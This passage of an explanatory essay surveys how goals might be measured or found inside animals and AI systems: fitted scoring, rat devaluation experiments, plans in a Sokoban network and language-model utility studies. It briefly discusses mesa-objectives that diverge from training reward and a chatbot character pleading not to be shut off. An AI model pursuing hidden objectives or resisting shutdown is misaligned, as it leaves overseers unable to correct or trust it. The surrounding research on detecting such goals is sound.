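0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
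| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score measures evidence, so 20 choices by a mouse that scores 0.37 per choice would typically give odds of more than 1,500 to 1 that it was a noisy cheese-seeker rather than a mouse moving at random. The score in the last row is high because a mouse that never goes to the cheese is as predictable as one that always does. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, because the best β is then half as large.

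An observer who doesn't know what the goal might be can list the things it could depend on and search for the utility function over those things that gives the highest score. The list should leave out the system's own actions. Otherwise the twitching robot, like any system that never acts at random, would get a perfect score for wanting to do exactly what it does.

This measure compares a goal-based description with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with a mechanical rule. This makes a large difference for simple machines. A thermostat that always made the choice that brought the room closer to 20 degrees would get the maximum score, even though a one-line rule predicts it equally well. A high score therefore shows that a goal predicts the system better than chance. It doesn't show that the intentional stance is better than the alternatives, which Dennett's reply about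 the lectern requires.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated the best policy each time. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 nats with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. But when they searched for the utility function that fitted best, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal made up of only those squares predicted the policy better than the true goal did.

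This counts against the idea that the best prediction will reveal a system's real objective, and so does a theorem in the same paper. If a system can affect some outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. For example, a mouse that can get fed only by reaching the cheese is at least as goal-directed towards being at the cheese as towards being fed. The score therefore can't identify the system's ultimate goal. The theorem is still useful in practice, because it means an observer can detect a plan for next week by looking at its effects tomorrow.

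The score also depends on the circumstances in which it is measured. In CoinRun, for example, the two possible goals would score about equally until the coin was moved. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining their score with experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues, to favour goals that still predict the system's behaviour after its surroundings change.

### Objections to measuring goals

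Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score can be an objective measure. Their first example is a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Since nothing the mouse does can get it cheese, every policy is equally good, and even wandering at random is optimal. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

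The measure doesn't have this consequence because, as MacDermott and colleagues prove, a system scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. If every policy achieves the same expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it is to act completely at random, so modelling the system as a noisy maximiser predicts its behaviour no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score possible in that maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They are equal, but only because none of them is goal-directed towards the cheese at all.

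The same theorem also applies to their stone that craves cheese, as they concede. They are less sure about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, because a modeller could say that its choices affect where it travels. But the proof requires only that all policies have the same expected utility, so if the utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, the score is again 0.

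A related objection is stronger. A hungry mouse might search an empty maze thoroughly, and an observer would predict its behaviour best by assuming that it was looking for cheese. It still scores 0, because the calculation uses the actual maze and does not allow for a false belief that there is cheese in it. The salmon whose stream has dried up gets the same score for reaching the stream. Dennett's informal method handles both cases easily because it attributes beliefs and goals together. The measure also conflates how much a system pursues a goal with how capable it is of reaching it, whereas some tests of language models try to separate the two.

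The second objection concerns how finely to describe a goal, and no theorem answers it. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, wants it now or later, or only wants to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. As with the thermostat and the bacterium, experiments can rule out some of these goals but not all, and the cliff results show that a narrower goal can score higher than the one that produced the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues say that their measure depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses.

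The third objection is that the measure assumes a single agent whose surroundings do not reason about it. If one of two mice in the maze sees the other walk away from the cheese, the other may be bluffing or may have a bad sense of smell, and the first mouse's best move depends on which. The second mouse faces the same problem about the first. An observer can treat the second mouse as part of the surroundings while its habits stay fixed, but not when each mouse adapts to the other. Game theory has methods for such cases, although Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but an agent may still have a goal even if it is hard to calculate.

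Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help identify its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal numbers which task the network had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways for a classifier to recognise it. The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because a different method of reading the networks might have succeeded.

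Overall, they think a score describes how well a system fits the model the observer has chosen, not an underlying property of the system. Dennett could accept the first half. But once an observer has chosen the variables, the score no longer depends on them. A mouse that ignores cheese will score close to 0 however much somebody wants to see it as a cheese-seeker.

### Discovered or projected

Okasha also asks whether goals in biology are found in nature or read into it. He gives three reasons to doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property shared by everything that biologists and philosophers have called goal-directed. First, biologists outside neuroscience and psychology rarely use the term. Second, the examples have little in common, and someone who understands how a tadpole becomes a frog has learned nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. Third, psychologists have found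 that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none.

Together these suggest a purely psychological explanation. A tadpole's development, a firefly's mating display and an immune response may belong together only because they all strike people as things that somebody with a goal would do or design. On this view, which Okasha calls projectivism, people project goals onto nature. He thinks it is right unless goal-directed processes share some inner mechanism, most plausibly a representation of the end state.

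Dennett's view challenges projectivists to explain why attributing goals helps predict behaviour. A habit of seeing purposes could explain why people believe a mouse is after the cheese, but not why the mouse turns left when somebody moves the cheese to the left. The calculation by Orseau and colleagues is a clearer example. The human designers chose which goals to consider, but the odds of 940 to 1 came from how well the models predicted the path, not from anyone's feelings about the triangle.

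Testing predictions also helps detect projection. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders and will make a long detour to reach their prey, even if they lose sight of it on the way. Experiments indicate that they follow a simple rule, turning according to whether they see horizontal lines, although they appear to study the ground and plan a route. Someone who attributed a plan to the spider would predict many of its detours correctly, but would go wrong where the lines led away from the best route. The rule predicts the spider's path in both cases, so by Dennett's standard the spider has no plan, though it may still be useful to say that it is after the prey.

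The same standard sorts the mixed collection of cases that worried Okasha. Saying that a tadpole wants to become a frog predicts little that we didn't already know, much like saying that the lectern wants to stay where it is, whereas saying that a fox wants a hare can predict how the fox will move on new ground. Dennett doesn't need the cases that pass to share a mechanism, because the pattern he calls real is in behaviour.

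Okasha is sympathetic to Dennett's claim that there is no sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one had them. He adds that no behavioural experiment could find such a line, since systems on either side of it would behave alike by definition. But he thinks that behaviour leaves a system's goal badly underdetermined, so projectivism remains partly persuasive. If "reach the cheese" and "stop being hungry" predict a mouse's behaviour equally well, an observer who insists on one of them is adding something that isn't in the behaviour.

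## Goals represented inside the system

Examining a mouse's brain might show whether it wants the cheese or only wants to stop being hungry, even if observing its behaviour can't. On the representational account, a system has an objective only if it contains an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. Two mice could then take the same path to the cheese but have different goals, because one remembers where the cheese is and the other only follows the smell.

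Okasha offers an argument for this account from human behaviour. People often drop a goal after one failure or drift into doing something else. Their behaviour then shows little of the persistence and plasticity that Nagel looked for, yet hardly anyone doubts that a person who gave up on an article had aimed to write it. This is probably because the person had the article in mind. The account also covers the salmon that remembers a dried-up stream.

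### Representation without consciousness

An inner state can represent something without anyone being aware of it. When a person reaches for a cup, the brain corrects the hand's path using estimates of the hand's position that the person never notices. Philosophers call such states subpersonal representations because they belong to part of the brain rather than to the person's conscious thinking.

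In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea explains what makes a state a representation without mentioning consciousness. The system must have a task, which is an outcome it produces in varied conditions and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has helped to stabilise. The inner state must correspond to something that matters for the task, as a fuel gauge varies with the fuel in the tank or a map shares the layout of a town. The system's use of that correspondence must also explain its success at the task. Shea distinguishes descriptive representations, which are correct if they match the world, from directive ones, whose function is to bring about what they represent. A represented goal is directive, like the target of 20 in a digital thermostat's memory.

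Desert ants show that an animal with a tiny brain can have states of this kind. An ant of the genus *Cataglyphis* wanders over bare ground until it finds food, then runs almost straight home. If an experimenter moves it before it sets off for home, it runs the distance and direction that would have led to the nest from its old position, then starts searching for the nest there. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf changed the length of ants' legs after the ants had walked out to food. Ants on stilts ran too far on the way home, and ants with shortened legs stopped too soon, which suggests that they took about as many steps back as they had taken out.

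The ant gets home by using an internal record of where the nest is, and this record can be wrong. The record therefore meets Shea's conditions for representing the nest's position, and it also guides the ant there. In a swimming bacterium, the chemical tags on its receptors might count as representing recent sugar levels, but nothing in the cell represents the place where the bacterium will end up.

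### Testing whether a rat presses for the food

It is harder to show that an animal represents the goal of a learned action. A rat that presses a lever for food may expect the food. Or past rewards may only have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so the rat can press without representing food.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for distinguishing these cases. The goal criterion requires that the action depend on whether the animal currently wants its outcome. The instrumental criterion requires that the action depend on whether it causes that outcome.

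Dickinson and Christopher Adams tested the goal criterion in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let some of them eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several rounds, these rats ate fewer pellets. The others got pellets and injections too far apart to connect the two. Both groups then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less.

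The design depended on leaving out the food, because if pellets had still arrived, the rats could have learned from scratch that pressing led to something nasty. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. To press less, a rat seemingly had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

Later experiments complicated this inference. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe studies in which rats that had fallen ill once after drinking sucrose kept pressing a lever for it as before, unless they had been allowed to taste it again. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed less even without tasting the food again. His rats could reach the food directly, whereas those in the other studies had to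 push a panel open after pressing the lever. Balleine and colleagues therefore suspected that the result depended on how close an action was to the reward.

To find out, they trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Some rats received the injection straight after the session and others six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, rats that had fallen ill straight away performed the final action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again performed the first action less, but the tasting had no effect on the final one.

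Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. The opening action depends on the value the rat has given sucrose by tasting it. This value can be out of date, so the rat can work for sucrose that it will find disgusting when it arrives. Representing a goal makes this kind of mistake possible. The final action seems to depend on a process more like the one that made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a signal for food. An animal can therefore perform an action less often after its outcome loses value, even if it isn't considering what the action will bring. This makes the devaluation test weaker evidence of a represented goal for actions performed right next to the reward.

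Practice can also remove the effect. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned a food 100 times pressed less for it after it was spoiled, but rats that had earned it 500 times did not. Psychologists say the heavily trained rats' pressing has become a habit.

### Stored values and planning

Two kinds of learning algorithm reproduce this contrast. A model-free algorithm stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each attempt:

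new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value).

Suppose a pellet is worth 5 to a rat, grooming is worth 1, and every lever press brings a pellet. After enough presses, the stored value of pressing settles at 5. If the experimenter then spoils the food, this value stays at 5 because only another press can change it, so the algorithm still chooses pressing over grooming. In a test without food, the value falls gradually. With a learning rate of 0.1, it is 4.5 after one press and 4.05 after two, and it takes 16 presses to fall below 1.

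A model-based algorithm stores what each action leads to and each outcome's current value, and it calculates the value of an action when it has to choose. A press is certain to bring a pellet, so while a pellet is worth 5, pressing is worth 1 × 5 = 5. Once the pellet's value drops to 0, pressing is worth 1 × 0 = 0, and the algorithm chooses grooming without having to press again.

Only the model-based algorithm represents the food. In the model-free one, the number 5 reflects how much reward pressing has brought, but not that the reward was pellets. If heavily trained rats work like the model-free algorithm, they press without representing a goal. On Dretske's account they still press for a reason, because the habit formed when pressing brought food. On the representational account they have lost the objective they began with, though an onlooker might notice no change until somebody spoiled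 the food.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models a rat that has both systems. Planning is slower but more accurate, which makes it worthwhile early in training, when the stored values are still unreliable. As in the classic experiments, the simulations devalue the food after either moderate or long training, lowering its value from 1 to −1 to represent poisoning.

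Real animals do not follow this pattern so neatly. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 training sessions still pressed less after free access to it. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats were insensitive to the food's value after two or eight sessions but sensitive after 16, the reverse of the usual order. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats lost their sensitivity within a few sessions when the lever's arrival signalled the start of each trial. The reward schedule also matters, since rats tend to stay sensitive if faster pressing brings more food, and to form habits if food becomes available only at intervals, however fast they press.

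A failed test may therefore reflect the training and apparatus rather than what the animal can represent. A success is more informative if the experimenter rules out a general loss of appetite. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. After limited training, they pressed less when they had just had 45 minutes' access to that flavour than when they had just had another flavour, although they drank about the same amount in both cases.

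Insects can show something similar. In 2019 Makoto Mizunami and colleagues taught crickets to associate a smell with water. After brief training, crickets that had drunk their fill no longer responded to the smell, but after long training they still did. The briefly trained crickets may have represented the water. But they had learned that the smell signaled water, not that they could get water by doing something, and a full cricket may be less responsive to anything connected with drinking.

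### How much to demand of an animal

To test Dickinson's instrumental criterion, an experimenter keeps the food the same but breaks its connection with the action. Suppose pellets arrive in 5 per cent of the seconds in which a rat presses and never at other times. The experimenter then adds free pellets in 5 per cent of the seconds in which the rat does not press. Pressing no longer affects the chance of getting food, and rats in such experiments press less, even though food still follows many presses.

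Some natural-looking behaviour fails this test. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger published an experiment in which a food bowl moved in the same direction as a chick but twice as fast. The chick could get the food only by walking away from it, which let the bowl catch up. The chicks mostly kept chasing the bowl. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes hold that only strict laboratory tests can establish whether an animal acts intentionally, so approaching food isn't enough.

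Okasha agrees with earlier critics that the instrumental criterion is too strong. To reason that an action would bring about an outcome, an animal must learn how outcomes depend on its actions. But it could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn this. Hershberger's chicks may have represented where the bowl was and wanted to reach it, but been unable to learn that walking towards it now had the opposite effect. The objection is convincing about whether an animal represents a goal, though the criterion remains a good test of whether it also represents how its own action leads there.

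Okasha prefers to call an animal's behaviour goal-directed when it is too flexible and complex to explain feasibly without beliefs and desires. Piping plovers may be an example. They pretend to have a broken wing and adjust the display to a predator's movements as they lead it away from their young. Scrub jays, which delay hiding food while other birds are watching, may be another. Okasha admits that this standard is vague. It also depends on how hard anyone has looked for a simpler explanation.

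The detours of the *Portia* spider illustrate that difficulty. Okasha attributes them to the simple rule about horizontal lines rather than planning, but a 2016 study by Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson makes this less certain. They placed *Portia* and other spider-eating jumping spiders on a tower with a view of two boxes, one of which contained prey. To reach a box, a spider had to climb down and take one of two walkways, and once it left the tower it could no longer see the prey. All the species took the correct walkway more often than the wrong one, even though they sometimes had to walk past the wrong one first.

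A rule for responding to whatever is in view at each moment cannot explain this by itself, because the spider must have remembered something from its time on the tower. It might have remembered only a direction or a landmark, which it could have picked out by following lines with its eyes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the spider represents where it is going than that it compares routes.

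Davidson would have said that none of these animals has beliefs or desires. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he discussed a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak tree when the cat has gone up a maple. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, we can ask whether the dog thinks the cat is in the oldest tree in sight. Davidson doubted that anything in a dog's behaviour could settle such questions. His main argument was that a creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise, which involves realising that something it believed was false. This requires the concept of a belief, which he thought creatures could get only by communicating with others in language.

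The argument may show that animals lack beliefs in a demanding sense, but an animal can have goals without such beliefs. When a desert ant has run the distance that should have brought it home and hasn't reached the nest, it stops running straight and begins to search. Its behaviour changes because its inner record was wrong, though it need not think about being wrong. Okasha also gives little weight to arguments that rule out animal goals in advance. If inner representations cause much of what humans do, the similarities between human brains and those of other animals are a good reason to expect that such representations also cause much of what some animals do.

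The philosopher Fred Adams sets a requirement related to Davidson's, that behaviour counts as cognitive only if the mental state driving it has concepts as its content. Sims objects in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that scientists of the mind study many states without such content. Sims ranks inner states on a scale by how far into the future they can be directed, from chemical processes that prepare a cell for what usually comes next to human thoughts about absent things. The scale makes room for simple animals, but it does not mark where preparing for something becomes having it as a goal.

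### Systems that search

Researchers can read and change every number inside an artificial network, so they can look for a represented goal more directly than in an animal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves.

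A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search for anything. Its designer searched through possible shapes for one that would work. Hubinger and colleagues call an objective inferred from a system's behaviour its behavioural objective. The cap's behavioural objective may be as trivial as the twitching robot's utility function. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the objective it uses in its search the mesa-objective.

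The mesa-objective can differ from the reward used in training. For example, a network rewarded for reaching doors that all happen to be red might learn to search for routes to anything red. The CoinRun agent made a similar mistake, but its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it searches for routes or has only learned reactions that move it to the right.

This definition requires search as well as a represented goal, so a satellite navigation device meets it but a digital thermostat does not. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one.

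### Inside a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its training was model-free, meaning that it started with no model for predicting the results of its moves, but it may have learned to make such predictions itself.

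They first tested whether the network's internal numbers contained information about its future moves. For each square, they trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from those numbers whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board, so most of the computation behind the predictions happened in the network rather than in the probes. Across the board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

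As the network ran, these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when one proved impossible, another replaced it. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move. During those steps, the routes became more accurate predictions of what it would later do.

A network can contain information that it never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the plan changed what the agent did. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box by either kind of route. Without any alteration, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then altered the network's internal numbers to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and to mark the start of the long route with the correct direction. The agent then walked the long route and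 solved the puzzle in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer of the network they altered, compared with about 30 per cent for random alterations of similar size. For box routes, the alterations succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with at most 32 per cent for random ones. The network therefore both contains these plans and acts on them, as Shea's account requires.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. The network keeps many grids of numbers, called channels, that match the layout of the board. In a channel for moving right, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. The connections between channels extend a route one square at a time, which amounts to a rough model of where each push leads. Walls and other obstacles produce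 negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes for the same box compete, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

To test whether these channels held the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues blocked them from carrying information from one step to the next. Blocking all 59 channels that represented routes lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Blocking the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while blocking 37 route channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3 per cent. Changing the channels directly also steered the agent more reliably than changing the numbers that probes had picked out, especially for the agent's own movements. The probes had given weight to some channels that merely varied with the plan.

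Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an optimiser in Hubinger's sense, and that its inner objective differs slightly from its training reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, so shorter solutions scored higher. But the numbers along a route don't get smaller as the route gets longer. The network usually chooses a short route because it connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses the other routes. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

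The network clearly plans, but it fits the definition of an optimiser only loosely. The numbers that make up a route also determine how strongly that route competes, so the network has no separate objective for scoring finished plans. It represents the targets and the ways to reach them, but not its preference for short routes, which comes from how fast routes grow. The target speed of Watt's governor similarly comes from how the whole machine fits together. A system can therefore pursue several things while representing only some of them.

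Sokoban is an unusually favourable case for finding plans inside a network, because the network's internal grids have the same layout as the board and researchers knew what a plan would look like. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

### Looking for goals without knowing which

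Safety researchers would like to detect goals that they haven't thought of in advance. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, therefore tried to build a classifier that recognises goal-directedness in general. They compare policies from different sources. One source picks policies at random, while another picks a random reward function and finds a policy that earns nearly as much as possible from it. A policy's score is

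G = P(policy | chosen to earn reward) / P(policy | chosen at random).

If each source supplies half of the policies, a classifier can estimate the score, G. When the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from the reward-seeking source, G is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. Xu and Rivera also use sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only some situations, because a policy that does well on them is more likely to need to look far ahead.

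In artificial worlds with ten states, the best clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. High-scoring policies tended to keep moving and to visit states with many onward connections. The classifier could therefore misclassify a system whose goal is to stay put, such as a robot guarding a door.

Xu and Rivera then applied the idea to a language model, training copies of it on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on one randomly chosen word or word fragment in each text, and others received feedback on every one. A classifier trained on the models' internal numbers could distinguish the two groups, even on a different set of problems. But feedback on one fragment is only loosely analogous to a sparse reward, and the experiment does not show that the copies given less feedback looked further ahead or had more of a goal. The classifier may have detected only how much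 feedback each copy had received. Xu and Rivera call their results preliminary and acknowledge that they have no agreed standard to check them against.

Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally to looking for goals inside systems. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In their view, a goal depends partly on the outside world, so it need not be fully present in the mouse's inner states. They also cite Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found that brain activity in mice encoded the animal's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

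In the yellow cheese example, an experimenter could offer the mouse yellow plastic. If the mouse went for it, there would be good reason to say that it represented its goal as something yellow, even if cheese had made the search worthwhile. A record of progress towards a place may be part of how a mouse represents that place as its goal, so the research on progress is less damaging than it seems. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that an inner state does not by itself show what it represents. On Shea's account, too, what a state represents depends on the task it serves and on what it corresponds to in the world. Bush and colleagues could identify some of the network's numbers as a plan to push a box only by comparing them with what later happened on the board.

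## Whether language models have objectives

The Sokoban network only plays Sokoban, so a question about its goals is clearly about one system. A language model can help a chemist and write a villain's lines for a novelist at the same time, so "the model wants to help" could be a claim about several different things.

### What could have the objective

If a language model has objectives, they might belong to its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who bases goals on selection or design will start with the weights, because they are what training shapes. By Butlin's test, learning to predict text would not make a model an agent, but later training on tasks with several steps could, because each action then changes what the model faces next. The same weights can produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a ruthless negotiator in another, so any goal the weights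 have must be common to both conversations.

Another candidate is a single conversation. A model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each time it processes the conversation so far, which serves as its memory. An instruction to sell a car for as much as possible can therefore guide hundreds of later replies without affecting other conversations produced by the same weights. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses the candidates in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. The hardware is a poor candidate, because a company may run successive replies on different machines, and each machine may serve many conversations at once. Chalmers favours something closer to the conversation. He also says a system has "quasi-desires" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with desires. This resembles Dennett's view but leaves open whether quasi-desires are real desires.

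The objective could also belong to a character the model plays. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds consider a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. A person would have had one object in mind. Shanahan and his co-authors conclude that the model keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far. When a chatbot begs not to be switched off, the wish to survive belongs to the character it is playing, much as the wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet. They add that this should not reassure anyone, because a system that plays such a character with access to email could do real harm.

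*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) helps to explain how a model could play such parts. A model that learns only to predict words has no goal beyond prediction, but it can predict an author's next sentence better if it represents what the author believes and wants. Developers now usually train models further to behave as one particular assistant. This makes the comparison with an actor less convincing, because an actor playing Hamlet has other wishes offstage, whereas the assistant's behaviour may be nearly all that users see.

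The objective could also belong to the model together with its tools and instructions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. A model on its own would stop after one reply, but a program can keep it running, store its list of tasks and show it any error messages. The combination may work on a problem for hours and try a new method whenever one fails, which gives it the plasticity and persistence that Nagel looked for.

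Shanahan has become somewhat more willing to use psychological words for such systems. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he argues that the word "belief" needs less caution as developers let models take in images, search the web and act in other ways. The word applies most naturally to creatures whose behaviour changes in response to what they learn about the world. The same seems true of "goal", because a system that can check its results can also adjust its behaviour.

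These candidates can have different goals at the same time. A tendency that appears in thousands of unrelated conversations is better evidence about the weights' goals than selling the car, which is a goal of one conversation.

### Utility functions fitted to choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to find such a tendency. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be scored as indifferent.

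Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² measures how much it varies, the probability that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ).

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and the two variances add up to 1, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. If the averages are equal, it should pick x half the time.

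Larger models fitted this description better. The largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the possible outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

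The researchers sampled the answers independently, so a model could not have been consistent by remembering its earlier choices, and whatever makes the answers fit together must come from the weights. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the models' internal numbers, and in larger models the probes did nearly as well as the direct fit. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. The probes are weaker evidence for this than the Sokoban experiments were for plans, because a probe can find information that a network never uses.

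Their most widely discussed result concerns the value of human lives. For each country, they fitted a curve to the model's choices,

U(N) = a × ln N + b,

where N is the number of people saved. They then worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about ten lives in the United States equalled one in Japan.

A weak preference could produce this ratio. Suppose a is the same for both countries, and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. The number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is then e^(0.23/a), which is about 1.3 if a is 1 and about 10 if a is 0.1. In both cases, with the same variances as before, the model would choose Japan only about 59 per cent of the time when the numbers of lives were equal. A large exchange rate may therefore mean either that nationality strongly affects a model's answers or that the number of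 people hardly affects them.

### When the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries came partly from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries on two scales. The four-point scale required it to favour one country at least slightly, and its answers formed a clear ranking. The five-point scale had "no preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose that option for every pair.

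Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation. For example, they reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human populations of different countries. They conclude that the answers are largely constructed in response to how the researcher asks.

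The lack of a neutral option can't fully explain the ranking. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that is indifferent between two options, and has no bias towards whichever option comes first, should give each label half the probability. Forced choices can therefore reveal indifference, and a stable ranking shows that something in the model leans one way. Similarly, a person might say that two cups are equally good but usually take the blue one when pressed. That would show that they lean towards blue, but not that they would give up ten red cups for the blue one. The model's developers may also have trained it to answer "no preference" on sensitive subjects, so it isn't obvious which format reveals its real preferences.

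### One ordering or several

A utility function with random variation assumes that each model has a single underlying ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven models with public weights. The models compared 50 jokes by how funny they were and 50 people by which of them a runaway car should hit. They also compared 50 American cities by population and 50 radioactive isotopes by half-life, where there are right answers.

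If every option's utility has the same kind of random variation, a model that picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. This is because A is further ahead of C than B is. The models broke this condition too often for chance to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

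Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent by itself, much as a group of worms with different tastes could produce a circle of preferences that no single worm had. A statistical mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the moral questions, GPT-OSS 20B needed the equivalent of about four rankings, while Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had these rankings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

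The results on factual questions make it hard to interpret every ranking as a set of values. It took nearly five rankings to describe how one small model, OLMo 3 7B, compared city populations, and the differences between them presumably reflect inconsistent guesses. The method also treats each comparison as a new draw from the mixture, so it cannot show whether a model would keep to one ranking throughout a conversation. If a model did, it would be more plausible to attribute preferences to the conversation than to the weights.

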